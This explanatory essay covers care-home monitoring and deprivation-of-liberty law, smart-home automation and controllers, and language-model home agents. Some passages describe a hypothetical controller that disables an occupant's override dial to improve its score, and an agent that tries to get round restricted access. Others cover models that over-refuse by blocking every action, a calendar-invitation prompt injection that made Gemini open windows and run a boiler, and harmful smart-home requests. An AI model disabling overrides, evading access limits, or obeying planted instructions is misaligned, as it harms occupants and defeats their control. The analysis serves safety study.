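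Nursing homes have similar problems. In *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care*, a review of earlier studies, the most common objection was that alarms did not work on their own, and the second was that staff became numb to them. Better sensors could reduce that fatigue. The bed sensor in *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* caught every exit and went off only about once every three days per patient, although 32% of its alarms were a nuisance. But even a reliable sensor depends on a nurse being nearby.

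Cameras with AI haven't yet shown a clear benefit either. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* compared matched groups of hospital patients and counted 17 falls with the system and 20 without it. Six of the 17 falls and four of the 20 caused injuries that the study graded as at least moderately serious. With so few falls, chance could explain both differences.

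### When a tracker replaces a locked door

When one resident keeps getting out, staff may lock in all of them. In *Informal caregivers and assistive technology in Norwegian nursing homes*, a daughter describes how her father, who was very fit, climbed the nursing home's fences and wandered off. Residents of his ward had been free to use the enclosed grounds on their own, but after his escapes the home locked the ward's entrance for everybody. His daughter liked the idea of a tracker that would let him walk alone, which might also have allowed the home to keep the ward unlocked for the other residents.

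*Social Innovation Toward a Meaningful Everyday Life for Nursing Home Residents* describes nursing homes with few fences, where restless residents wore GPS trackers and could take long walks without staff following them. The homes first discussed the tracking with residents, relatives and doctors.

The best measurements of what happens to residents come from a Dutch study, *Association between freedom of movement and health of nursing home residents* (van Liempd, Bolt and colleagues, 2024). It followed 46 people with dementia who moved from units with code-locked doors to a new home where they could walk through the whole building and its enclosed gardens. Wristbands helped to stop them from leaving the site alone, so the barrier was now at the edge of the grounds instead of the door of each unit.

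Before the move, residents averaged 54.3 on an agitation scale that runs from 29 to 203. One month after it, they scored 8.8 points lower. After nine months they were still 6.5 points lower, and care staff rated them as feeling more at home. Their balance and mobility got slightly worse in the first months, which the researchers had not expected.

COVID-19 killed many residents during the study, and 20 of the 46 dropped out in all. Deaths can't explain the early improvement, because 44 were still taking part after one month. The new building might explain it, since it also had better lighting and furnishings and easier access to nature. Without a control group, the study can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the open doors. The staff who scored the residents also knew which building the residents were in.

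There is less evidence for GPS on its own. *Mobile Safety Alarms Based on GPS Technology* reviewed 16 studies. In one, more than half of the users thought the alarm had increased their freedom, and in another, more than half of the staff thought trackers could save some time. *State-of-the-Art Sensors for Remote Care of People with Dementia during a Pandemic* found no randomised trials of location technology for people with dementia. The case for trackers therefore rests mostly on the opinions of people who use them, which are good evidence of how free people feel but poor evidence of whether trackers prevent injuries.

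In the interviews for *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, many people with dementia firmly rejected permanent tracking, and some said they would accept less safety in return for privacy. One man, Mr Schwarz, expected that someone who kept walking to a forbidden lake would face reproaches afterwards. Tracking can therefore make people reluctant to go out, even when it is what allows them to.

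Refusing monitoring can also be difficult. *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies* points out that nursing homes may fit sensors in every room or monitor residents unless they opt out. A family that has struggled to find a place is unlikely to turn it down because of sensors.

### When supervision becomes deprivation of liberty

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to deprive someone of liberty only for listed reasons and under a legal procedure. It also entitles the person to have a court decide quickly whether the detention is lawful. A care home resident has these safeguards only if her care counts as a deprivation of liberty.

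From 2014 to 2026, UK courts used the Supreme Court's test from the Cheshire West case. A person who could not legally consent was deprived of liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if she was content, the place was homely and the carers meant well. Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (2026) explains that "not free to leave" meant carers would stop her from leaving permanently, whether or not she had ever tried. Replacing a door keypad with a tracker would not have changed the result if staff still intended to bring her back.

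The test was clear, but it covered many people. Solicitors Journal reports that applications in England rose from 13,715 in 2013–14 to 137,540 the next year and about 300,000 a year by 2022–23, with a backlog of more than 120,000. 39 Essex Chambers' *Three members of chambers appear in a landmark Supreme Court decision* (2026) puts the number of people in England and Wales whose care counted as a deprivation of liberty at about 400,000.

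On 2 June 2026, seven UK Supreme Court justices unanimously overruled Cheshire West (2014) in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). The case arose from a Northern Irish plan to let people without legal capacity consent to their confinement through their wishes and feelings. The justices held that European case law had never used the Cheshire West test. Courts must instead consider the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how carers apply them. They can also consider the purpose of the restrictions, the normality of the setting, whether the person objects and how closely their situation resembles a prison cell, but no single factor is decisive.

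Solicitors Journal gives the example of an 84-year-old woman with advanced dementia who lives behind a keypad door under constant watch. She calls the home "my place" and has never tried to leave. Under the 2014 test, this arrangement would almost automatically have counted as a deprivation of liberty, but now it may well not.

The new approach can also mean that someone under much closer control is not considered deprived of liberty. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* describes a 25-year-old man with severe learning disabilities and autism whose carers supervised him continuously, limited his access to the community and physically redirected him when necessary. The judge decided that this was not a deprivation of liberty, because the restrictions protected him and helped him take part in daily life.

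A person's objections can count towards a finding that they are deprived of their liberty. Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026) covers the case of a woman known as BW. Judge Hilder found that BW was objecting "as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do" and that the state still owed her safeguards. In another October case, described in the same publisher's *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (2026), a person's objections to a curfew counted as strong evidence of a deprivation of liberty. The article also criticises how hard it can be to find out how judges are reaching these decisions.

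### Whose consent counts?

A person lacks legal capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, remember or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. After Cheshire West, someone who lacked capacity to decide where to live could not consent to being confined where they lived. An outside body had to authorise the confinement, usually the local authority for a care home and a court for a private home.

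The 2026 ruling sets a lower standard for what it calls valid consent. A resident can give it if she is aware enough of her living arrangements to know and communicate whether she is happy with them. If there is serious doubt, nobody may assume that she consents.

Supporters of this approach can argue that it takes the resident's wishes seriously. The old rule put a resident who liked her home in the same legal category as one who hammered on the door to get out, and scarce assessors spent time on both. Three charities that intervened in the case, the National Autistic Society, Mencap and Mind, opposed the decision. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* quotes them calling it "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation".

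The charities have good reason to worry about how anyone will find out what a resident wants. The people who see her every day are often the staff who control the door, and a resident who depends on them may not complain. In *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care warns assessors that sedation, fear of consequences or not wanting to be a burden can hide a person's wishes. It recommends speaking to family as well as staff, and visiting several times if necessary.

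The building can also hide an objection. The department treats attempts to leave as a sign of objection, but Sturge and colleagues found homes that disguised their exits with murals or blinds. A resident who can't find the door will try to open it less often, and may look content as a result. A record of every time she tried a keypad would be more useful to an assessor than a general impression that she had settled in.

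Courts may not accept signs of contentment as consent. AR could express preferences and emotions, but the judge was not satisfied that he understood his arrangements well enough to give valid consent. He still lost the Article 5 safeguards, because the judge had already decided that he wasn't confined.

Valid consent to confinement does not count as consent to care and treatment, according to the Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty*, and providers must still act in a person's best interests. Being happy with her home does not mean a resident has agreed to a tracking bracelet. 39 Essex Chambers explains that opponents can't appeal the Supreme Court's ruling to the European Court of Human Rights because it did not decide any particular person's rights.

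### Sensors on quarantined front doors

During the COVID-19 pandemic, local authorities in parts of China fitted sensors, sometimes called electronic seals, to the front doors of people in home quarantine. A typical door sensor has a magnet on the door and a switch on the frame. When the door opens, the magnet moves away from the switch and the device sends an alert.

A door sensor on a quarantined home works like an exit alarm on a dementia ward. The door still opens, so people can escape a fire, but they stay inside because they expect officials to respond if they leave. The sensor doesn't show whether someone has left or just taken in the shopping, so a household may have to explain an innocent opening. It also monitors everyone who lives there, including anyone who isn't under quarantine.

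A care home restricts residents mainly for their own protection, whereas quarantine protects other people, so the consent of the person confined matters less in justifying quarantine. Article 5 specifically allows lawful detention to prevent the spread of infectious disease.

### When the reason for a lock has gone

Quarantine normally has an end date, after which there is no reason to keep a sensor on the door. A care home has no comparable date for reconsidering a lock, because dementia gets worse. If the Norwegian father became too frail to climb the fence, the other residents would stay locked in until someone remembered that the home had locked the door because of his climbing.

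An official authorisation helps because it expires, and somebody must then check whether the restrictions are still necessary. The backlog often delayed this check, and people whose care no longer counts as a deprivation of liberty will lose it. In AR's case, the judge declined to order a review hearing, though the local authority offered to fund an independent advocate for 12 months and anyone with a dispute could return to court.

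According to the department's guidance, staff can reduce restrictions before an authorisation expires, without a review or a new application. A care home that no longer needs a locked door can therefore unlock it.

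## Automation rules and optimisers that pursue the wrong aim

A household automation usually has no review date, so it keeps running after the family's habits change. It can also go wrong on its first day if it conflicts with other rules in the house.

### Two sensible rules and a locked door

Suppose a family sets up two rules. One locks the front door when everyone has left, judging by the location of their phones. The other turns off the keypad while the house is empty, so that a burglar who has watched someone type the code can't use it. The grandfather has no registered phone. One morning he is weeding the front garden when his daughter, the last of the others to leave, drives to work. The software switches the house to Away, which locks the door and turns off the keypad, so his code doesn't work.

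Either rule alone would have let him back in. With only the first, he could have typed the code, and with only the second, the door would have been unlocked. The family is imaginary, but real presence detection can miss people in the same way.

*A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) describes several ways rules can clash over one device. In an "execution conflict", two rules give the same actuator opposite commands, and one rule applies whenever the other does. For example, one rule might turn the heating on below 18°C while another turns it off below 18°C if a window is open. A checker that looked only for such clashes would not flag the grandfather's two rules, because one moves the bolt and the other controls the keypad.

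Chains of rules are also hard to spot. *SHACR* (2026), which proposes a way to resolve conflicts between automations, gives the example of three harmless-looking rules at an apartment entrance. When something trips the motion sensor, a presence rule sets an internal flag. An unlock rule then opens the front door because the flag is set and it is daytime.

A home with 30 automation rules has 435 pairs of rules to check and 4,060 groups of three. *Toward user-centric feature composition for the Internet of Things* (2015) observes that even experienced programmers find sets of rules hard to write and reason about, because each rule is separate from the others.

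Many automations also contain mistakes. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) lists errors that users make, such as sending a service the wrong data, which makes the whole automation fail. In other cases, the user leaves out a condition, so the automation acts without a necessary check. A missing condition can be more dangerous because it is harder to notice. People soon notice a heating rule that never runs, but a locking rule that doesn't check whether anyone is outside can seem to work for months.

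### Testing rules on simulated occupants

Rules that work in an undisturbed house can fail once people start operating the devices. *From Ideal to Real* tested this by fuzzing, or feeding a system many varied inputs to expose faults, with language models standing in for occupants. The researchers simulated one room with seven devices, including a heater, an air conditioner and a window, using real weather records from 2018 to 2023. Every 30 simulated minutes a language model reset the devices, and every minute a checker tested ten policies. One policy forbade heating and cooling at the same time, and another required the window to be closed in Away mode.

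Without a language model, the room broke only four of the ten policies, and rarely. Violations of every policy became more likely with a language model, and the policies on temperature, humidity and the window seemed the easiest to break. The undisturbed room did worst in cold weather, so rules that pass a test in summer may fail in winter.

These simulated occupants are a poor guide to how often real people would cause problems. The study used small, older models (Vicuna and Llama 2), and its prompt coded a running device as 1 but an open window as 0. A model that mixed up the codes would have opened the window while giving reasons to close it. The checker also counted a violation whenever an occupant turned off the heater in a cold room, even though, from the occupant's point of view, the override had worked as intended.

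### Controllers that plan and controllers that learn

An optimiser replaces many separate rules with one score. In model predictive control, the software uses a model of the building to find the plan with the best score for the next several hours, carries out the first step and plans again. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions, receives a score for each result and gradually favours actions that lead to higher total scores. Either method can avoid contradictory rules, but a mistake in the score affects every decision.

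As the earlier example of a room at 15°C showed, much depends on the weight the score gives to comfort. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by testing twelve weights with one predictive and two learning methods in a simulated Brussels house with a heat pump and a family of five. At the highest weight, the three methods differed by at most 2% in energy use, whereas replacing the penalty for discomfort with a firm limit changed energy use by 7 to 33%.

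The choice of score therefore mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Yet researchers often set the score's weights by trial and error. Liebeskind and colleagues note that a review of 79 studies found 68 scores set this way.

The researchers had to treat even the firm limit as a very large penalty rather than an absolute rule, because the simulated heat pump could not cool the house and a test could start with the temperature already outside the limits. At high comfort weights, the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour of discomfort grew about a hundredfold, so a designer may have a good reason to accept an occasional cool hour.

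### A month in an Indiana house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested each method for a month in an occupied 1920s house. After adjusting for weather, the heat pump used 18.1% less energy under predictive control than with a constant set point, and 20.9% less under reinforcement learning. The 95% confidence intervals were about 4% to 31% and 3% to 38%, so it is unclear which method saved more.

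Some of the savings came from colder rooms. The house averaged 19.9°C under ordinary control, 19.1°C under predictive control and 18.3°C under the learning controller, while the occupants said they preferred 19.5°C on average. When the researchers excluded the effect of lower indoor temperatures, the savings fell to 11.3% for predictive control and 8.0% for the learning controller.

The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learning controller. The first report came on its second day, after the house had become cold, and the controller quickly gave comfort more weight. The other two came when the house was at 18°C, the temperature the occupants had asked for at that hour. A controller can hit its target and still leave people cold, because a stated preference may not match how they feel on a particular day.

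The controller's model of the house also wrongly implied that sunshine cooled the rooms. No occupant could have noticed this error, and the electricity bill would not have revealed it, because the controller still saved energy.

Learning controllers can also make a building more comfortable. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes one that ran in a real building for a two-month cooling season. It improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. Its developers first trained it in simulation, which is common because occupants would otherwise have to live with its early mistakes.

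### One person at 30°C, two at 25°C

A short formula can show how a score neglects someone. Suppose a cooling system on a hot day minimises this hourly cost:

0.4(35 − T) + 0.3 × n × max(0, T − 25)

Here T is the indoor temperature in °C, which the system keeps at or below 30, and n is the number of people in the room. The first part is the cost of cooling, 0.4 for each degree below 35. The second is discomfort, 0.3 per person for each degree above 25.

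With one person in the room, each degree above 25°C saves 0.4 in cooling and adds 0.3 in discomfort. The cost therefore falls from 4.0 at 25°C to 3.5 at the 30°C limit, so the system leaves the occupant hot. With two people, each degree still saves 0.4 but adds 0.6 in discomfort. The cost rises from 4.0 at 25°C to 5.0 at 30°C, so the system holds 25°C.

The system lets the room reach 30°C when it counts only one person, so a test with a couple would not have revealed the problem. The couple can still be affected if one of them is asleep and the sensors miss her, because the system then counts one person.

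### Why penalising overrides can backfire

The designer might try to fix this by adding 1 to the cost for each recorded override. This works for the lone occupant. If they turn the dial down at the start of the hour and get 25°C, the cost for that hour is now 4.0 + 1 = 5.0. Holding 25°C from the start has a cost of only 4.0, so the system does that.

If the system can also disable the dial, it lets the room reach 30°C, the log shows no overrides, and the hour's total is 3.5 again. The override penalty is zero, just as it would be if everyone in the room were satisfied. The total is also lower, and therefore better under the formula, than the 4.0 for satisfying the occupant. Raising the override penalty to 100 would not help, because a disabled dial never triggers it.

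Some thermostats already accept remote commands to lock their controls, as Xcel Energy's customers found in 2022, but in that case a company chose to send the command. There seems to be no documented case of a building controller learning to disable a dial to improve its score. A controller could have a similar effect without a lock. If a dial barely changes the temperature, people may stop using it, and the log will look as though they are content.

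Giving the system a kinder goal may not protect occupants' ability to override it. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a system devoted to human welfare would have no reason to destroy the people it serves, but could still benefit from making an override less likely, since that need not hurt anyone. The problem is worse when only a few people can override the system. If one employee out of 200 has that power and the goal weights everyone's welfare equally, her welfare counts for only 1/200 of the total.

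Clark's argument is theoretical and applies to a highly capable system that treats its goal as settled and places no value on being corrected. A system would have a reason to keep overrides if it expected them to catch its mistakes.

### When a machine has reason to accept being overruled

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine would have a reason to let a human switch it off. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow or stop it. The robot aims to benefit the human but is uncertain how much the action is worth to her, while switching off is worth zero.

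Suppose a home system could let a bedroom warm up to save money. It estimates a 70% chance that this is worth 2 to the occupant and a 30% chance that it is worth −3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. If the system asks first and the occupant always chooses what is better for her, she allows the change only when it is good. Asking first is then worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the system does better by letting her decide.

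Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that, if the human is rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the robot acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the occupant chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 1.4 − 2.3e, which still beats acting at once as long as she is wrong less than about 39% of the time. If the system were 95% sure that the change was good, she would have to be wrong less than about 7% of the time. (The paper uses a more forgiving model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.)

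Sometimes a machine should not defer to the person using it. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But the same reasoning could justify ignoring a care home resident with dementia, so it matters who decides whether her choices are mistakes.

The model also assumes that asking never inconveniences the human, that there is only one decision to make, and that her answer is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A thermostat that woke her at 3 a.m. to ask permission would violate the first assumption. Designers also can't simply make the system as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

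The cooling system in the earlier example lacks the uncertainty that the result depends on. It treats 0.3 as the true value of a person's discomfort, so an override only adds to its costs. In the off-switch game, the machine would treat an override as evidence that 0.3 was too low.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In their example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one its code suits. If the assistant always asks, she has to approve code without knowing which kind it is, and the average payoff is 1. Under the best joint plan, which has a payoff of 1.75, the assistant runs code for the old system without asking, since a mistake there does little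 harm, but asks before running code for the new system, which could crash an old computer.

Under the best plan, the assistant therefore sometimes bypasses her, even though she is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information made the assistant defer less. The problem could arise in a home, where the controller may have the weather forecast but only the occupant knows she has a fever.

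*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the original model to multi-step situations where the machine learns from rewards when to ask. Whether the machine defers then depends on those rewards, so badly chosen ones could weaken the override as well as overheat the room.

### Scores that depend on preferences the system can change

The off-switch game treats the occupant's preferences as fixed, but living with a system can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob, who initially dislikes them. He rates the first one −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one 100. If each step is scored by Bob's opinion at that moment, the system scores highest over three or more steps by converting him.

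A cooling system could have the same incentive. Keeping the couple comfortable at 25°C costs 4.0 an hour. Suppose the system updates its comfort limit from their feedback, and 100 hours at 27°C would get them used to the heat. Those hours would cost 4.4 each, or 40 more in total than staying at 25°C. Afterwards, 27°C would cause no recorded discomfort and cost only 3.2 an hour, so the system would recover the extra 40 in 50 hours. A system that planned only a day ahead would have no reason to do this, but one that planned for a whole summer would.

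That might be fine, since many people would happily get used to a slightly warmer house for a lower bill. But an elderly couple who stopped complaining could still be in danger from the heat. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe welcome or unwelcome influence, so you can't tell which it is from the formula alone.

Scoring everything by the person's original preferences can instead keep those preferences from changing. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system started, it would keep showing them to him, even if he might otherwise have changed his mind. The researchers compared eight definitions of what such a system should aim for. Each either led to undesirable influence or ruled out so much that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. Planning over a shorter period reduces some kinds of influence but can encourage others.

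### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can also help its user while leaving someone else with fewer options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated small grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes to help the user. They measured each person's empowerment, meaning how much that person's actions affected the state of the grid three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less empowerment than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

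Researchers tested 100 random layouts at each of four levels of assistant ability. The highest and lowest rates of disempowerment both occurred when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that inferred the user's goal and pursued it disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, while one that tried to keep the user's options open did so in 27%. More ability did not always make things worse for the bystander.

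In one layout, the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the assistant left her there because the user never needed to go to that corner. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have freed her by accident, so part of the harm the study measured is a failure to help. That failure would still matter in a house, where a system that serves only the account holder might leave the spare room unheated while a guest sleeps in it.

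The researchers also tried an assistant that gave the bystander's options the same weight as the user's. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased her control in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user did worse. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each person, just as the designer of the cooling system had to choose the value 0.3.

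These results come entirely from simulation. The paper's workplace example, an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, is plausible but hypothetical.

### What occupied homes have shown so far

In real homes, people have written faulty automations, sensors have missed occupants, and a learning controller has left people too cold. So far, only theoretical or simulated controllers have learned to disable a dial, change people's preferences to suit the controller's score, or block a bystander.

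Short field tests could easily have missed such problems. Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of published tests of reinforcement learning in residential buildings before their study, and some of those took place in a test room or a demonstration building. Their controller acted by changing the thermostat's set point, so it had no direct way to disable the dial. It updated its cost weights every day, giving more weight to comfort, but most of the values it was learning were still changing when the month-long test ended.

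## Language-model agents that run homes and buildings

A language-model agent can use any device the household has connected to it, and it chooses which ones to use for each request. The learning controller in the Indiana house could change only the thermostat's set point. An agent connected to a building's locks and heating can operate them directly, whereas Luna, the agent that managed a shop's staff, could only type "STOP" to an employee who was about to leave.

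### From a request to a command and back

If a woman tells her home that she is cold, the model uses her words, the sensor readings and the device list to pick a tool, such as one that sets a radiator valve. The software then sends the command and reports the result. If the valve is offline, the model can choose again and may switch on a plug-in heater instead.

A fixed rule would have stopped at the broken valve. The agent's second choice helps if the heater stands in the open, but it could start a fire if someone has hung washing over the heater, which a device list is unlikely to show.

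*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested whether repeating this cycle makes models more reliable. The study gave six models 250 requests that mixed valid and invalid instructions for several devices. Each model answered in a single attempt, then with improved instructions, then in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing, and finally in a loop that also kept notes on the model's earlier mistakes.

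The score, out of 100, fell with each wrong or missing command. The best result was 89.9, from a Grok 4 model with improved instructions and no loop. Five of the six models did slightly worse in either loop than in a plain single attempt, though most differences were within the margin of error. Every command has equal weight in the score, so missing a command for a lamp lowers it as much as missing one for a lock.

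The models did much worse when something had gone wrong. In 25 test cases involving problems such as power cuts, cloud outages and sensors that disagreed, the best average was 48.6. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez conclude that the loops helped here, but their figures hardly support this. The six models averaged 43.4 with a single attempt, 43.5 with the basic loop and 42.3 with the loop with notes. The researchers chose models partly for their low cost, so stronger ones may cope better.

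They also connected an agent to a running copy of Home Assistant, with dummy devices and a few real ones, such as a smart light. They bypassed the built-in interface for language models because it excludes administrative tasks, and gave the agent a temporary access token that a user could revoke immediately. When they asked for information from a restricted part of the system, the agent could not access it but tried to find the answer with the tools it had. This persistence is welcome when a valve is offline, but less welcome when a household has deliberately restricted the agent's access.

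An agent can also harm an occupant when every device works correctly. It may misread a well-meant request, mistake a stranger's words for a request, or obey a user who means harm. Asking the user to confirm an action can catch a misreading or a stranger's command, but it won't stop a user who means harm, because that user will confirm the action.

### Misreading a well-meant request

A fixed rule has to name particular devices, but people often tell an agent only what they want. *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) describes an assistant that runs on a small model inside the home and sorts commands into three kinds. "Turn on bedroom light" is direct, "The room is too hot" is indirect, and "I want to relax" is ambiguous because people relax in different ways. In one of the paper's examples, the model is told that guests are arriving and turns on the living-room light and heater, though nobody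 mentioned either.

Before AdaHome carries out an ambiguous command, it shows the user its plan to approve or correct. Lim and colleagues describe this as an extra safeguard for sensitive actions such as unlocking a door. But "unlock the front door" is a direct command, so a check on ambiguous commands would not stop it, even if the voice came from the television. The same small model also decides which commands are ambiguous, and it can get that wrong.

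The researchers turned off user feedback in AdaHome's main tests, so these tests don't measure how many mistakes its confirmation step prevents. With 12 predefined devices, AdaHome handled 86.7% of direct commands correctly.

AdaHome also learns from the plans that users approve or correct. When a new command resembles an old one, it gives the old answer a weight of

S³ × e^(−0.1t)

where S measures how similar the two commands are, up to 1 for a perfect match, and t is the number of days since the old one. An answer therefore loses half its weight in about a week. The system then takes a weighted average of the old answers to estimate whether each device should be on.

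The formula does not account for who gave the command. Suppose that a week ago a woman asked the system to make the room cosy and approved turning on the heater. Yesterday her husband made the same request three times and had the heater left off each time. Her answer now has a weight of 0.50 and his three total 2.71, so the system puts the chance that the heater should be on at about 15%, even if she is the one asking.

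In a test with repeated requests, AdaHome matched the user's preferences 88% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a method that added past interactions to the prompt. This is a clear improvement for someone who lives alone, but in a shared home, the person who talks to the system most would have the most influence over what it does for everyone.

Commercial assistants have reliability problems too. Diaz (2026) reports in *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini* that Google released a large update to Gemini for Home, its smart-home assistant, in October 2026 after the assistant had been performing poorly.

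### Words that nobody addressed to the house

A home contains plenty of speech and text that isn't meant for the agent. For *PromptShield Home*, researchers acted out 17 short scenes in a home with cameras and a smart speaker. In each scene, the system had to carry out a proposed action, block it or ask the user. Fourteen scenes called for no action. They included speech from a television, people talking to each other and a yoga pose that looked like a fall. The other three were two clear commands and a real fall.

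A system that never acted would score 82%, so the researchers measured safety and usefulness separately, by counting how often a system acted when it shouldn't have and how often it acted when it should have.

Eight of the nine setups tested, all built on models that can process images or sound, acted wrongly in at most one of the 14 scenes. But all nine missed the real fall, and only one carried out either of the two clear commands. The most accurate setup, in which models played specialist roles, blocked all 17 actions and so scored the same as a program that does nothing.

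Giving a model more information didn't always help. When the researchers gave one vision model automatic transcripts of the speech, it acted wrongly in four of the 14 scenes, partly because the transcripts contained errors. A model that processed the sound directly asked the user what to do in at least 82% of the scenes. This may not have reflected caution, because the model changed its decision in 16 of the 17 scenes when the researchers repeated one version of the test.

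The researchers compared these models with simpler detectors that respond to a keyword or a body position. They worked out what a detector would do in each scene, without running one, and concluded that it would act in all 17. They then calculated that a system that always made the best choice between the detector and the vision model would be right in 16 scenes, or 94.1%.

This figure is weaker evidence for combining them than it appears. If one program always acted and another never did, a perfect method of choosing between them would be right in all 17 scenes, even though neither program analyzes the scene. The hard part is choosing which to trust, and nobody has built a method for that yet. More practically, the researchers suggest using a sensitive motion sensor to detect possible falls and the language model to rule out false alarms. That would work only if the model stopped dismissing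 real falls.

### An invitation that opened the windows

A television can set off a smart home by accident, but an attacker can also plant a command on purpose. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated this by sending a user of Google's Gemini assistant a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read the invitation and followed the instructions.

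The researchers used this method to open the windows, turn on the boiler and switch off the lights in an apartment. These were three of the 14 attacks in the study, according to the AI Incident Database. The attacker needed only a way to send an invitation or an email, not the user's password.

The attack worked because one assistant could both read messages from outsiders and control the home. Gemini needed only to read the calendar to answer a question about the user's day, but a stranger's text in the calendar could make it use the home controls too. A separate assistant with no access to the windows could have read the same invitation without any risk of opening them.

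On 22 February 2025, the researchers told Google about the attacks, and Google asked for 90 days to fix the flaws. It added filters to detect planted instructions, tightened its handling of suspicious links and began asking users to approve risky actions, including device control. Google says it then repeated the original attacks, with many variations, to check that the defences worked. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had used them on a working product.

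Despite the fixes, Caswell (2026) reported another flaw in June 2026 in *Google Gemini security flaw lets hackers hijack your Android phone via WhatsApp*. According to Mondo's *Noćna mora na Androidu*, the security firm SafeBreach showed that Gemini could pick up hidden instructions from ordinary phone notifications, even if the user never opened the message. The researchers could again open windows and turn on a boiler, and could also change the temperature. Google has since blocked this attack too, and there is no evidence that criminals used it.

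Google writes in an account of its defences that this kind of attack is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". That seems right, since an assistant that reads a household's messages will keep receiving text from strangers. Google also lists user approval among Gemini's built-in defences, which is a useful further barrier, but only if the user reads and understands the request. Someone who has approved the heating every morning for a month may approve a request to open a window without noticing the difference.

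### When the user means harm

An ordinary access check can't stop an abusive administrator. A language model could in principle do better by recognising that a request is cruel and refusing it.

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) tested how often models refuse harmful requests. They wrote 400 requests for 16 simulated settings, including a smart home where the agent could operate devices, view a camera and unlock a door. The smart-home requests included harassing a former partner through access the user had kept, making a tenant's home unpleasant to force them to pay rent, disturbing a guest, tampering with a neighbour's devices and disabling carbon monoxide detectors.

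The researchers gave these requests to seven open models, either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether each agent had done harm or tried to. Every agent was least safe at the start. Llama 3.1 8B, the least safe model, avoided harm in 5.7% of cases when the harmful request came first, 38.8% after one ordinary task and 57.8% after 20. The safest, a Gemma 4 model, avoided harm in 82.9% of cases at the start and 91.8% at its best.

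These are averages over all 16 settings, and only 25 of the 400 requests concerned homes. The pattern could still matter in homes, because people often ask a home assistant for one thing at a time. If each request starts a new session, the model handles every request when it is least safe.

Sun and colleagues suggest having an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before anyone uses it. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt made the models safer but did not eliminate the gap. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with short, agreeable sentences, Llama 3.1 8B avoided harm in 90.5% of cases after 20 tasks, but its score on one test of ordinary tool use fell from 78% to 50%. The model answered in text instead of using its tools, so some of its apparent safety was probably inaction, as in PromptShield Home.

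The researchers didn't test closed commercial models, partly because the companies' own filters may block harmful requests before they reach the model. The results therefore don't show how Gemini would respond to a landlord who wanted to force a tenant out by cutting the heat.

An agent can refuse a harmful request only if it can tell that the request is harmful. A landlord who says he wants to force a tenant out gives the agent a reason to refuse, but he could instead ask it to set the flat to 12°C overnight, as someone might do to save energy in an empty flat. An agent that knew the tenant was at home might question the request, but it would have to monitor the tenant to know that. Even if the agent refused, the landlord could still lower the temperature with the ordinary app.

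### How much a model may do alone

The damage from any of these failures depends partly on what a model can do without a person's approval. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They set out four levels of responsibility:

1. The model gives advice, and a person decides what to do.
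2. The model produces something, such as code or a set of parameters, and a person reviews it before it takes effect.
3. The model acts alone when little is at stake, for example by changing a comfort set point.
4. The model acts alone when its commands directly affect safety, for example by controlling emergency ventilation or shutting down a boiler in an emergency.

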